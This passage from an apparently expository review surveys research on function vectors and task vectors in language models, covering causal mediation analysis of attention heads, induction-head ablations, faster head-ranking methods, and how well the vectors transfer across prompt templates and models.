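All three procedures use the last token, but other tokens could also carry information about the task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) uses prompts in a question-and-answer format. Its main experiments take the state at the last colon, but it also tests the "Q", the colon after it, the line break before the "A", and the "A" itself. It inserts each state into the matching position of a zero-shot prompt, after a separate search for the best layer. Testing more positions takes more computation, but a failure at the last token alone would not show that the model has no representation of the task. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* averages over all positions in the prompt. This is reasonable for a topic, but for capitalisation it would mix the spelling and meaning of the example words into the vector.

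The chosen layer must be late enough for the last token to have collected enough from the demonstrations, but early enough that its state still represents the rule rather than a particular answer. A vector taken too late, after the dummy query "plum", may just make the model output "Plum". Hendel and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all their models, although these had between 28 and 60 layers. Nadaf's best layers were on average about a third to a half of the way through the model. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives a similar account of the last layers. Information about the task probably persists there, but the model re-encodes it to predict the next token, and a linear projection no longer recovers it as a separate direction. The best layer for insertion is therefore the one where the vector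 is complete and later layers can still act on it, though the model may infer the rule at a different layer.

Replacing and adding are more closely related than they look. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) writes Hendel and colleagues' vector as a difference:

```
θ = h_L([S, x′]) − h_L([x])
```

Replacing h_L([x]) with h_L([S, x′]) is the same as adding the difference h_L([S, x′]) − h_L([x]) to it. This removes everything the last token had collected from the test query, so the later layers have to retrieve it again from the query token. Adding an average keeps this information, but the sum may be unlike any state the model normally produces. For instance, adding a raw average includes the shared offset twice.

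If each hidden state is the task's average plus independent noise, averaging over n prompts divides the noise by √n, leaving 26% of it with 15 prompts and 10% with 100. Hendel and colleagues used only one prompt for each vector. In LLaMA 7B, they made 50 vectors per task, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query, and vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. This helps explain why a single prompt was often enough.

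Methods that add a vector also need a scaling factor. Nadaf tried values from 0.5 to 5, but these can't be compared directly across models, because his vectors had an average length of about 10 to 13 in the Mistral models and about 280 in the Gemma models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* rescales every vector to length one before multiplying, which makes vectors within a model comparable. Comparing models would also require dividing by the typical length of each model's hidden states. If the factor is too large, the added vector can outweigh the query. On the word-length task, for example, the model might answer "5" for every word. Checking that the outputs still vary with the input would catch this problem.

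Researchers who try many settings risk choosing one that succeeded by luck. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers choose the final difference-in-means vector from candidates across layers and token positions. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024), which applies mean-centring to function tasks, searches a grid of all its settings. Hendel and colleagues chose their layer on a separate development set. Nadaf instead reported, for each prompt template, the best accuracy on 50 test prompts across all the layers and factors he tried. With so few prompts, the best of many settings will tend to look several points more accurate than it is. Choosing the settings on one set of queries and reporting accuracy on another removes this bias.

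## Finding the attention heads that carry the task

A vector taken from the whole hidden state includes contributions unrelated to the task. To separate out the task-related part, Todd and colleagues looked for individual attention heads whose output makes the right answer more likely, and built their function vectors from those heads alone.

The method, causal mediation analysis, measures how much of a cause's effect passes through one intermediate variable. The cause here is the correct pairing of inputs and outputs in the demonstrations. The effect is a higher probability of the right answer, and the intermediate variable is the output of one attention head at the last token.

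### The indirect effect of one head

The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect 100 few-shot prompts for a task, each with ten correct demonstrations, that the model answers correctly. Average each head's output at the last token over these prompts.
2. Write 25 shuffled-label prompts for the same task, also with ten demonstrations. Run the model on each and record the probability of the right answer.
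3. Run each shuffled-label prompt again, but replace one head's output at the last token with its average from step 1 (activation patching). The later layers then run as usual on the changed hidden state.
4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the probability in step 3. The difference is the head's indirect effect on that prompt.
5. Average the head's indirect effects over the 25 prompts and then over all tasks. This gives its average indirect effect. Do the same for every head in the model.
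6. Rank the heads and keep the top few. For each task, add up the averages of these heads from step 1. The sum is the function vector for that task.

```
mean output:      ā_ℓj(t) = (1/100) Σ_p a_ℓj(p)
indirect effect:  IE_ℓj(q) = f(q | a_ℓj := ā_ℓj(t))[y] − f(q)[y]
average effect:   AIE_ℓj = (1/|T|) Σ_t (1/25) Σ_q IE_ℓj(q)
function vector:  v(t) = Σ_(ℓj in A) ā_ℓj(t)
```

Here p runs over the clean prompts for task t, and q runs over its shuffled-label prompts. The model gives the right answer y probability f(q)[y], T is the set of tasks, and A is the set of top-ranked heads. The sum in the last line is possible because each a_ℓj is a full-length vector in the residual stream. In the usual description of a transformer, a layer joins the short outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one matrix. Multiplying each head's output by its own block of that matrix and adding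 the products gives the same result.

For a worked example, take a shuffled-label prompt that ends with "stone →". The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Run | Probability of "Stone" |
|---|---|
| Correct demonstrations | 0.90 |
| Shuffled demonstrations | 0.35 |
| Shuffled demonstrations, average output of head A patched in | 0.43 |
| Shuffled demonstrations, average output of head B patched in | 0.34 |

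The indirect effect of head A is 0.43 − 0.35 = 0.08, and that of head B is −0.01. Shuffling the labels caused a drop of 0.55, and head A alone recovers about 15% of this. The patched-in vector is an average over 100 different queries, so it is unlikely to have supplied the word "Stone" itself. If head A has a mean effect of 0.06 on capitalisation, 0.09 on antonyms and 0 on past tenses, its average indirect effect over the three tasks is 0.05.

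That would put head A near the top of a real ranking. In GPT-J, the highest average indirect effect was about 0.053, so patching in that head raised the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points on average. The maximum was about 0.047 in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 0.037 in the version with 70 billion. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that most heads have almost no effect, and that the high-scoring heads barely overlap with those that respond most consistently to a concept across prompt formats.

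An important head can still get a low score. If the capital letters in the shuffled outputs already raise the probability of "Stone" to 0.95, no head can score more than 0.05 on that prompt. Averaging over tasks also hides specialised heads. A head with an effect of 0.36 on one task and none on 17 others would average only 0.02.

Patching one head at a time also misses heads that only work together. If the model needs the outputs of two heads to apply the rule, patching in either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero. If either head is enough by itself, both get a high score, although the model needs only one of them. Disabling single heads during an ordinary few-shot run detects two heads that the model needs jointly, but misses two heads that can substitute for each other, so both kinds of evidence are useful.

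### From the ranking to a function vector

For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues varied the number of heads in the sum and found that accuracy began to level off at about ten heads for most tasks, though some tasks improved with more. For larger models, they used more heads, roughly in proportion to the model's total.

| Model | Heads in total | Heads in the function vector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
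| Llama 2 (7B) | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

In GPT-J, the top ten heads are mostly in the early-middle layers, and the high-scoring heads are fairly consistent across tasks. At the last token, these heads attend most strongly to the demonstrations' outputs, such as "Cat" and "River". These heads have a much larger effect together than any one of them has alone. Adding the function vector to shuffled-label prompts raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%.

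The researchers ranked the heads using only the 18 abstractive tasks that GPT-J could do, but they used the same ten heads to build vectors for selection tasks, taking new averages from prompts for each task. GPT-J extracted the right item from a zero-shot prompt much more often with these vectors than without them. This is evidence that the heads carry information about tasks in general, not just those used for the ranking.

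It does not show that these are the best heads for selection. Choosing the middle item of a list might depend on heads that track position, which antonym and translation tasks would not identify. If a selection vector works badly, the ranking may have left out the relevant heads, or the model may have no compact representation of the task. Repeating the ranking on selection tasks would distinguish these explanations.

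### Does the model need these heads?

Patching does not show whether the model depends on a head when the examples are correct. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this by disabling heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B.

They compared function-vector heads, which have a high average indirect effect, with induction heads, which many researchers had considered the main mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains "green lamp" and later "green" again, the head attends to "lamp" and makes it more likely to come next.

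The two types are easy to confuse in a few-shot prompt because both would attend to the outputs of the demonstrations, "Cat" and "River". An induction head would do so because the prompt ends with an arrow and these tokens followed the earlier arrows. The two types differ in what they add to the hidden state. Copying "Cat" or "River" does not help the model to answer "Stone", but information about how the outputs relate to their inputs would.

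Sequences of random tokens separate the two types of head because they contain no task, only repetition. Todd and colleagues used such sequences to measure how much each head in GPT-J attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. Three of their top ten heads had high scores (0.31, 0.49 and 0.56, where 1 means all attention goes to that token). Several of the others attended to the outputs in few-shot prompts but showed no such pattern on random tokens.

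Yin and Steinhardt ran a similar test on all 12 models. They repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and averaged each head's induction score over 1,000 such sequences. They compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by average indirect effect. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. The function-vector heads were also in slightly later layers than the induction heads.

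However, the two scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads scored about as high for function vectors. So a typical function-vector head behaves more like an induction head than a random head does, even if it is not among the strongest induction heads.

The ablation experiment had the following design:

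1. Rank the heads by average indirect effect on 26 tasks, with 100 prompts per task.
2. Disable between 1% and 20% of all heads, starting from the top of the ranking. Do the same with the ranking by induction score, and with randomly chosen heads.
3. Measure few-shot accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 other tasks, with 100 prompts per task.
4. Repeat the experiment, but spare the heads that the two types share. When disabling function-vector heads, skip any head in the top 2% for induction, and when disabling induction heads, skip the top 2% of function-vector heads.

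Ranking heads on some tasks and testing them on others guards against selecting heads that matter only for the ranking tasks. The researchers disabled a head by mean ablation, which replaces its output with its average output over their task dataset. An average over many tasks keeps what the head adds to every prompt and removes what distinguishes one task from another. Setting the output to zero would remove both, and could put the model into a state it never normally reaches. The main findings were the same when the researchers replaced the output with zeros or with the output of another random head.

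Without step 4, disabling function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than disabling induction heads, and disabling induction heads lowered it more than disabling random heads. When the shared heads were spared, disabling induction heads had little effect, comparable to disabling random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two types was wider in larger models. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, disabling either type had similar effects.

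This is good evidence that the larger models use function-vector heads in ordinary few-shot prompts. Disabling heads identified on one set of tasks hurt performance on another set, and disabling the same number of other heads hurt it much less.

The control for shared heads is incomplete, though. It spares only the top 2% by induction score, and a typical function-vector head scores just below that threshold. Disabling function-vector heads therefore also removes a good deal of weaker induction behaviour. That loss is unlikely to explain the result in the larger models, where removing much stronger induction heads did little harm.

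A fall in accuracy also does not show what information the model lost. The model might no longer be able to identify the rule, or it might have lost something else it needs to answer, such as the range of allowed outputs. The type of error would help distinguish these cases, as it did in Yang and colleagues' ablations.

The size of the average indirect effect is not a reliable measure of how much a model depends on its heads. Yin and Steinhardt found no clear trend in the scores as models grew, although the gap between the two ablations did grow. Two Pythia models, with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, had especially high scores, which may be because each of their heads is large relative to the model. The score is safer for ranking heads within a model than for comparing models.

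### Why earlier ablations pointed to induction heads

Earlier researchers had good reasons to credit induction heads with in-context learning. According to Yin and Steinhardt, Olsson and colleagues (2022) observed that in-context learning improved at the same time in training as induction heads appeared, and that it got worse when they removed those heads. Bansal and colleagues (2023) and Crosbie and Shutova (2024) later removed induction heads from larger models, and few-shot accuracy fell.

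The correlation between the two scores can explain the fall in accuracy. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads and only 20 of them matter for few-shot tasks. If these 20 are around the 90th percentile for induction, disabling the top 10% by induction score will remove about ten of them, along with 90 heads that don't matter. Losing those ten lowers accuracy, which makes induction heads seem important. Yin and Steinhardt saw signs of this problem in the first version of their own experiment. As they disabled more heads, the two sets of disabled heads overlapped more, and the effect of removing induction heads approached that of removing function-vector heads.

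A second source of confusion was the measure. Olsson and colleagues did not measure accuracy on few-shot tasks. They measured how much better a model predicts a token late in a text than one near the beginning:

```
token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500
```

The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. A large token-loss difference means that the extra 450 tokens of context greatly improve the model's predictions. Yin and Steinhardt calculated it over 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of training text, while disabling each type of head except for the heads shared by both types. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads, the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy, although this gap shrank as models grew.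 In the smallest models, removing either type had little more effect than removing random heads.

A plausible reason is that long texts repeat names and phrases, which an induction head can copy. On a capitalisation task, the answer "Stone" does not appear in the prompt, so there is nothing to copy. Both measures have been called "in-context learning", but a claim about one does not carry over to the other. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure is the main reason for the disagreement. Model size also contributed, since Olsson and colleagues got their first evidence from models with one to three layers, and the two types of head differ least in small models.

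Selection tasks would be a useful further test because the answer is in the prompt and can be copied. An induction head might contribute more to picking the last item of a list than to giving an antonym, and an average over 19 tasks could hide this difference.

### Heads that change type during training

Induction heads also develop earlier than function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt examined the seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply, then levelled off or fell slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and gradually strengthened until the end of training.

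Many of the heads that became function-vector heads began with high induction scores, comparable to those of the specialised induction heads. These scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. None of the final induction heads had been a strong function-vector head earlier.

They offer two explanations. The first is that induction is a stepping stone, which the model learns quickly before some heads switch to a more effective mechanism. This fits the order of events, but some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. The second is that a function-vector head combines induction with something else, and its induction score falls only because its attention is divided between several jobs. If so, heads with a low induction score should matter less for few-shot tasks, yet removing them hurt performance considerably. Disabling induction heads during training would test more directly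 whether function-vector heads depend on them.

Few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads appeared. A mechanism other than function-vector heads, possibly induction, must therefore have caused the early improvement. The ablations were run on fully trained models, so they do not rule this out.

### Choosing heads without patching each one

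Causal mediation is slow because it requires a separate run of the model for each head. GPT-J has 448 heads, so testing them all on 25 prompts for each of 18 tasks takes 201,600 patched runs. Two methods from 2026 replace these runs with a score that a researcher can calculate for all heads at once.

| | Causal mediation | Relevance | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high score means that | patching in the head's average makes the right answer more likely | the answer depends on the head's attention to words that define the task | the head's output is unusual for the tokens in the prompt |
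| Runs per prompt | one for each head | one forward and one backward | one forward, once averages over ordinary text are available |
| Accuracy of the vectors | the standard for comparison | higher with one set of heads for all tasks, similar with a set for each task | comparable |

**Relevance.** Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, use a method called AttnLRP to trace the model's score for the right answer back to the attention weights. At each operation, the method divides the score among the inputs according to how much each contributed, and an input's share is called its relevance. Ordinary gradients can do something similar but become noisy at non-linear operations, so AttnLRP has special rules for these. For instance, when a layer divides a vector by its overall size, AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant, and when the model multiplies two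 quantities, each gets half of the relevance.

They applied this to prompts that state the task in words, such as "Find the antonym", followed by a query. In each instruction they marked by hand the words without which the task would be undefined, such as "country" in an instruction to name the country a capital belongs to. A head's score is the relevance of its attention from the last token to these words:

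```
score of head h = Σ_(j in J) max(R_h(j), 0)
```

where J is the set of marked tokens and R_h(j) is the relevance of the head's attention weight on token j. A few-shot prompt contains no such words. The closest equivalent might be the outputs of the demonstrations, since function-vector heads attend to them, but the experiment did not test this.

Pham and colleagues compared the top 20 heads by relevance with the top 20 by average indirect effect in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The two sets had few heads in common, all in the middle layers. Vectors from the relevance heads were more accurate in all three models, by up to 19.4 percentage points. The relevance method was also about 500 times faster on average. On Llama-3.1-8B it processed 1,308 prompts per minute, compared with 1.6 for causal mediation.

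The advantage in accuracy appeared only when all tasks shared one set of heads. With a separate set for each task, the two methods were about equally accurate. So causal mediation can find suitable heads for a single task, and its weakness seems to come from averaging over tasks. With the shared set, only the relevance heads gave useful vectors for capitalisation and translation. This may be because the average gives more weight to tasks with large changes in probability, while capitalisation and translation depend on other heads.

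Pham and colleagues also changed how they insert the vector. The standard method adds the outputs of all selected heads at one layer. They instead put each head's average output back at that head's own position in the model, so they don't need to search for the best layer. This raised accuracy for both ways of choosing heads, by up to 15.6 percentage points.

Todd and colleagues had tried a similar method on GPT-J and found that it worked about as well as the single sum, with better results for past tenses and worse ones for French translation. The experiments used different models and prompts, so it is unclear which difference matters. One reason to expect some benefit is that one of GPT-J's top ten heads is in layer 24, and adding the sum at layer 9 inserts that head's output 15 layers too early. Whether the later layers can still use it presumably depends on how similar the representations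 in those layers are.

**Deviation from average behaviour.** Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, begin with a prediction of what a head would add to the hidden state if it treated each token in its usual way. From a large sample of text, they estimate how much attention the head pays on average from one token of the vocabulary to another, and what vector it usually moves from each token. If no token occurs twice in the prompt, the prediction is

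```
w_t = W_st / Σ_u W_su
ẑ = Σ_t w_t μ_t
deviation = 1 − cos(z, ẑ)
```

where s is the last token, and t and u run over the tokens in the prompt. W_st is the average attention from s to t in texts that contain both, and μ_t is the average vector that the head moves from t. The head's actual output is z. The deviation is 0 if z points in the predicted direction and 1 if it is at a right angle to it.

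The prediction does not depend on token order, so it is the same for a few-shot prompt and a version with its outputs shuffled. Any difference in a head's output between the two must therefore be part of its deviation, which makes the measure relevant here. A head can deviate because it attends to unusual positions or because the tokens it attends to carry information from their context. For example, the hidden state at "River" may contain information about its relation to "river", which an average over all occurrences of "River" would lack.

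A head can also deviate for reasons unrelated to the task. When Adler and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 by their deviation on ordinary text, they found known in-context heads near the top, but also heads that track position. For function vectors, they measured deviation on prompts for a task and inserted the differences between actual and predicted outputs instead of the average outputs that Todd and colleagues use. Subtracting the prediction should remove part of what the head adds to any text with these tokens, much as subtracting a baseline does for whole hidden states.

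They report that these vectors were about as accurate as vectors from heads chosen by causal mediation, and that a single prompt could be enough. The single forward pass does not include the computation needed for the averages, which the researchers estimated elsewhere in the paper from samples of up to two million tokens. But the same averages can be used for any number of tasks.

The two methods can reach similar accuracy while choosing different heads. Pham and colleagues obtained working vectors from two mostly different sets. Several heads may carry the same information, or one set may act earlier than the other on the same pathway. In either case, a ranking identifies one group of heads that is sufficient to trigger the task, rather than a single list of the heads that carry it.

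Neither of the faster scores measures what happens when a researcher changes a head's output, so a head with a high score still needs a causal test. One way to save runs is to shortlist heads by relevance or deviation and patch only those. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, patching a shortlist of 50 heads would take about 5% of the runs of a full search, but it would miss any important head that the faster score had ranked too low.

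## Inserting the vector into new prompts and scoring the result

Researchers test a candidate vector the same way whether it comes from whole hidden states or from selected attention heads. At one layer, they add the vector v, multiplied by a scaling factor α, to the last-token hidden state h of a new prompt, giving h + αv. If v carries the capitalisation rule, the model should then complete "stone →" with "Stone". How often it does so depends on the new prompt, how answers are scored and which settings the researchers tried.

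Todd and colleagues keep α at 1 and insert the function vector about a third of the way through the model, which is layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. When the model generates several tokens, they add the vector again at each new one.

### From shuffled labels to ordinary sentences

New prompts vary in how closely they resemble the prompts that produced the vector. Shuffled-label prompts are the closest, followed by zero-shot prompts, which still have the markers "Q:" and "A:". A new template changes the markers too, to "In:" and "Out:" or "x:" and "f(x):", for example.

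Todd and colleagues reported the following averages over six tasks in 2023 (accuracy in per cent):

| New prompt | GPT-J alone | GPT-J with vector | Llama 2 (70B) alone | Llama 2 (70B) with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 39.1 | 90.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |
| Zero-shot | 5.5 | 57.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |
| Shuffled labels, 20 new templates | 32.3 | 76.2 | | |
| Zero-shot, 20 new templates | 6.2 | 40.0 | | |

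The examples in a shuffled-label prompt help even with the vector inserted. Without them, accuracy falls by 33 points for GPT-J and 13 for Llama 2. On 34 further tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector is lower, at 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2.

The averages were 15 and 18 points lower on the new templates than on the original one, with standard deviations of 14 and 17 points, so the researchers are generous to call performance similar. Accuracy still stayed far above the level without a vector, so most of the effect does not depend on the exact markers.

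The averages also combine tasks with very different scores. On zero-shot prompts, GPT-J with the vector gave the correct capital city 83.2% of the time but the correct past tense only 19.7% of the time.

In the most distant setting, Todd and colleagues put the query word into an ordinary English sentence and let GPT-J continue it. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared within the first five generated tokens.

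| Sentence | Antonym | Capitalise | Past tense | Plural | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 55.2 | 94.3 | 49.3 | 82.9 | 51.2 |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 67.7 | 84.5 | 67.2 | 72.2 | 41.7 |
| When I think of x, I usually | 61.1 | 76.1 | 16.1 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| A sentence about looking x up in a dictionary | 46.0 | 97.8 | 55.8 | 81.1 | 45.6 |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 52.7 | 81.5 | 57.2 | 77.0 | 44.2 |

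Without a vector, GPT-J scored at most 12.5% in any of these cases and usually below 3%. It completed 'The word "limitless", means' with "without limits" when no vector was added, and with "finite" when the antonym vector was added.

The last sentence is the most informative for antonyms because it prompts for a synonym. With the antonym vector, GPT-J gave the opposite word 52.7% of the time, compared with 2.4% without it. So the vector did more than help the model follow a request already in the prompt.

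Across the columns, the same sentence produced antonyms, capitalised words, plurals or French words depending on the vector, which a general signal to answer in one word could not explain. However, the query words also differed between tasks, and the model may be more likely to produce a past tense after a verb and a plural after a noun. Inserting all five vectors after the same query words would remove this doubt.

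These scores are not directly comparable with the zero-shot scores, because producing the right word anywhere in five tokens is easier than getting the first token right. This may be why the past-tense vector did better in four of the five sentences than on the zero-shot prompts it more closely matches. For capital cities, some sentences led GPT-J to name the capital even without the vector. When continuing "If you ever travel to x, you have to visit", it named the capital within ten tokens 23.2% of the time without the vector and 70.4% with it.

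The continuations also show that a vector can encode more than the task it came from. After translating the query word, GPT-J with the French vector sometimes kept writing in French, although every demonstration was a single word. Adding the vector at every step may partly explain this. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Brumley and colleagues (2024) found that a related kind of vector made text less fluent when they applied it over several steps.

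### Weak tasks and layer profiles

In GPT-J, the function vector had little effect on four tasks: lower-casing a word's first letter, naming an athlete's sport, giving a synonym and classifying sentiment. GPT-J could do all four when the prompt included demonstrations.

Many words have several acceptable synonyms, but the dataset lists only one for each, so the model could give a valid synonym and still be marked wrong. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the filtered test set normally contained only queries for which GPT-J had produced the listed synonym after demonstrations. Lower-casing has no such ambiguity, yet it failed while capitalisation scored 70.5%. The ten heads may carry less of the information needed for lower-casing, or the later layers may need information from the examples that a single vector does not supply.

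The best layer for insertion also depends on the task. For transformation tasks such as antonyms and plurals, the vector works in early and middle layers, but its effect drops almost to zero in late ones. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the drop comes after about layer 48 of 80. If the vector only raised the score of certain words, it should work at least as well near the output, where few layers remain to interfere with it. Todd and colleagues therefore conclude that the vector triggers further computation in the middle layers.

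For selection tasks in GPT-J, accuracy is fairly constant across layers, although many of these tasks still peak in the middle. This is possibly because the answer is already in the prompt, so a late layer might only need to copy one of the listed items, whereas finding an antonym takes several steps. But the two kinds of task look more alike in the largest Llama 2 model, where accuracy on selection tasks often also drops sharply at around layer 48. The contrast may therefore reflect how GPT-J handles lists rather than a general difference between the tasks.

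### Moving a vector between templates

Nadaf examined changes of wording more systematically in his 2026 preprint. He wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks. The antonym templates included "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?". He extracted a mean-difference vector for each template, then inserted it into prompts with the same template and with each of the other seven. There are 56 ordered pairs of different templates per task, and 4,032 over all 12 tasks and six models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

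On the three tasks involving letters that he had expected to fail, accuracy with the vector averaged over the six models was 47% for writing a word in capitals (the templates ask for the whole word, as in "STONE"), 63% for naming its first letter and 13% for reversing it. For comparison, each cell below gives accuracy in per cent with no demonstrations, with five demonstrations, and with the vector on the template it came from.

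| Model | Whole word in capitals | First letter | Reversed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 7 / 86 / 41 | 17 / 26 / 36 | 0 / 7 / 3 |
| Llama, instruct | 23 / 94 / 73 | 27 / 38 / 78 | 5 / 47 / 19 |
| Gemma, base | 6 / 100 / 72 | 45 / 36 / 61 | 4 / 28 / 9 |
| Gemma, instruct | 40 / 100 / 87 | 41 / 15 / 75 | 34 / 26 / 39 |
| Mistral, base | 1 / 8 / 3 | 23 / 43 / 57 | 0 / 15 / 3 |
| Mistral, instruct | 3 / 8 / 9 | 11 / 30 / 72 | 1 / 7 / 4 |

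The two Mistral models named only 18% and 10% of capital cities even after five demonstrations, so we can conclude little about the vector from their failure on that task. The prompts or the scoring may have suited this family badly. The best result on reversal, 39%, is only five points above what the same model achieved with no help. The instruction-tuned Llama model is a more useful case because it reversed 47% of words after five demonstrations but only 19% with the vector, so the vector lacked something that the demonstrations supplied.

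On the first-letter task, the vector did better than five demonstrations in all six models. This isn't enough to conclude that the vector represents the rule better than the demonstrations do, because the vector's score is the best from many settings, the demonstrations' score comes from only one, and this task is graded leniently.

Moving a vector to another template usually lowered accuracy only slightly. Among tasks with more than 10% accuracy on their own template, the average loss was between 1.9 points (Gemma, instruct) and 5.8 points (Mistral, base). In the base Llama model, antonyms went from 73.8% to 74.4% and plurals from 84.5% to 88.7%, while English-to-Spanish translation fell from 83.3% to 65.6%. Similarity of style between templates made no detectable difference, and transfer from one question to another was no better than from a question to a symbolic template.

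The source template mattered much more. In the base Llama model, the vector from "{X} in uppercase is" scored 0% on its own template, but the vector from "The uppercase version of {X} is" scored 90%. Someone who tested only the first template would have concluded that Llama has no usable vector for this task. A vector's accuracy on its source template correlated strongly with its accuracy on other templates (0.80 to 0.93, depending on the model), so a vector that failed to transfer was often poor to begin with.

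### Similar vectors and similar effects

It would be convenient to predict transfer from the vectors themselves. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

```
cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)
```

The cosine similarity of u and v is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Nadaf found almost no connection between cosine similarity and transfer. The correlation over all tasks ranged from −0.20 to +0.13, depending on the model. The task a vector came from explained 40 to 59% of the variation in transfer accuracy, and adding cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more.

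The overall correlation can even have the wrong sign. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model it was −0.19, although the average correlation within a task was +0.14. This happens when the tasks with very similar vectors tend to be those on which no vector works. For word reversal, for example, Nadaf found that on average 80% of the variation among the eight vectors lay along a single direction, more than for any other task, yet these vectors rarely made a model reverse a word. They may be similar mainly because they all contain the same information about format, which every mean-difference vector picks up from its demonstrations.

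The cosine may still be useful, however. Nadaf counts 4,616 pairs in the base Llama model that have similar vectors but poor transfer, yet each model has only 672 template pairs. The analysis must therefore count the same pair at several layers, including layers where even a good vector has no effect, which would weaken any correlation. Comparing pairs only at the best layer would be a fairer test.

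Work on broader behaviours has found similar results. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, but all seven types had the intended effect on average, and none was clearly best. A vector worked better when the activation differences in its training set had higher cosine similarity to one another. Similarity within the training set may therefore be a better sign of a vector's quality than similarity to another vector.

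### The templates name the task

The transfer results are hard to interpret mainly because almost all of the templates state the task, a problem that also arose with capital cities. The vector may therefore add only an instruction to answer at once. Such a vector would transfer well between templates, because each new template states the task again, and it would also be insensitive to style. Both findings are therefore compatible with a vector that contains no rule.

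The correlation between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with the vector does not show whether the vector triggers an existing ability or only makes models answer directly. Either kind of vector would work best where the models already had the answer.

Inserting the vector for one task into a prompt that names another would help. Suppose the prompt is "The plural of river is".

| Inserted vector | Expected if vectors mean only "answer at once" | Expected if vectors carry a rule that overrides the prompt |
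|---|---|---|
| Plural | rivers | rivers |
| English to Spanish | rivers | río |

The two accounts predict the same answer in the first row, which is the kind of test Nadaf ran, and different answers only in the second. Even there, the answer "rivers" would be ambiguous, because the wording of the prompt might override a rule in the vector. A neutral prompt such as "river →" avoids this conflict. An "answer at once" vector would have no task to apply, while a vector with a rule should still work. Todd and colleagues used mostly neutral zero-shot prompts and sentences, so their lower scores are better evidence that the vector represents the task.

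### Reliability across 36 models

Most of the results so far come from a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and Hendel and colleagues' state-replacement method on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They used 11 tasks: antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions.

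The score for each combination of model and task is the accuracy with the vector divided by the accuracy with five demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of combinations whose score passed each level.

| Method | Above 50% of five-shot accuracy | Above 75% | Above 90% | Above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
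| State replacement, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Even after a long search, function vectors came close to the accuracy achieved with demonstrations in only about half of the combinations. In about a quarter, they did not reach half of the five-shot accuracy.

The row for default settings somewhat understates how well the method can work. For models with up to 14 billion parameters, Da Silva and colleagues summed 2 or 16 heads, fewer than Todd and colleagues had used for the two smaller Llama 2 models. Some models needed far more. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the vector for capital cities had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and accuracy kept rising up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. Translation out of English also worked better with 64 or 128 heads than with 32 or fewer. In these cases, it seems that no small set of heads carries the task, or at least that the ranking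 did not find one.

The failures had no simple pattern. State replacement worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, improved the results with function vectors on average but made state replacement worse. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures, including the numbers of layers and heads, and found nothing that explained the differences.

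Eight of their 11 tasks are translations, and none involve transforming strings or selecting from a list, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often a capitalisation vector would work. The percentages do show that a result from one model is weak evidence about another, and that a failure in a new model may be due to the settings.

### How the scoring changes the result

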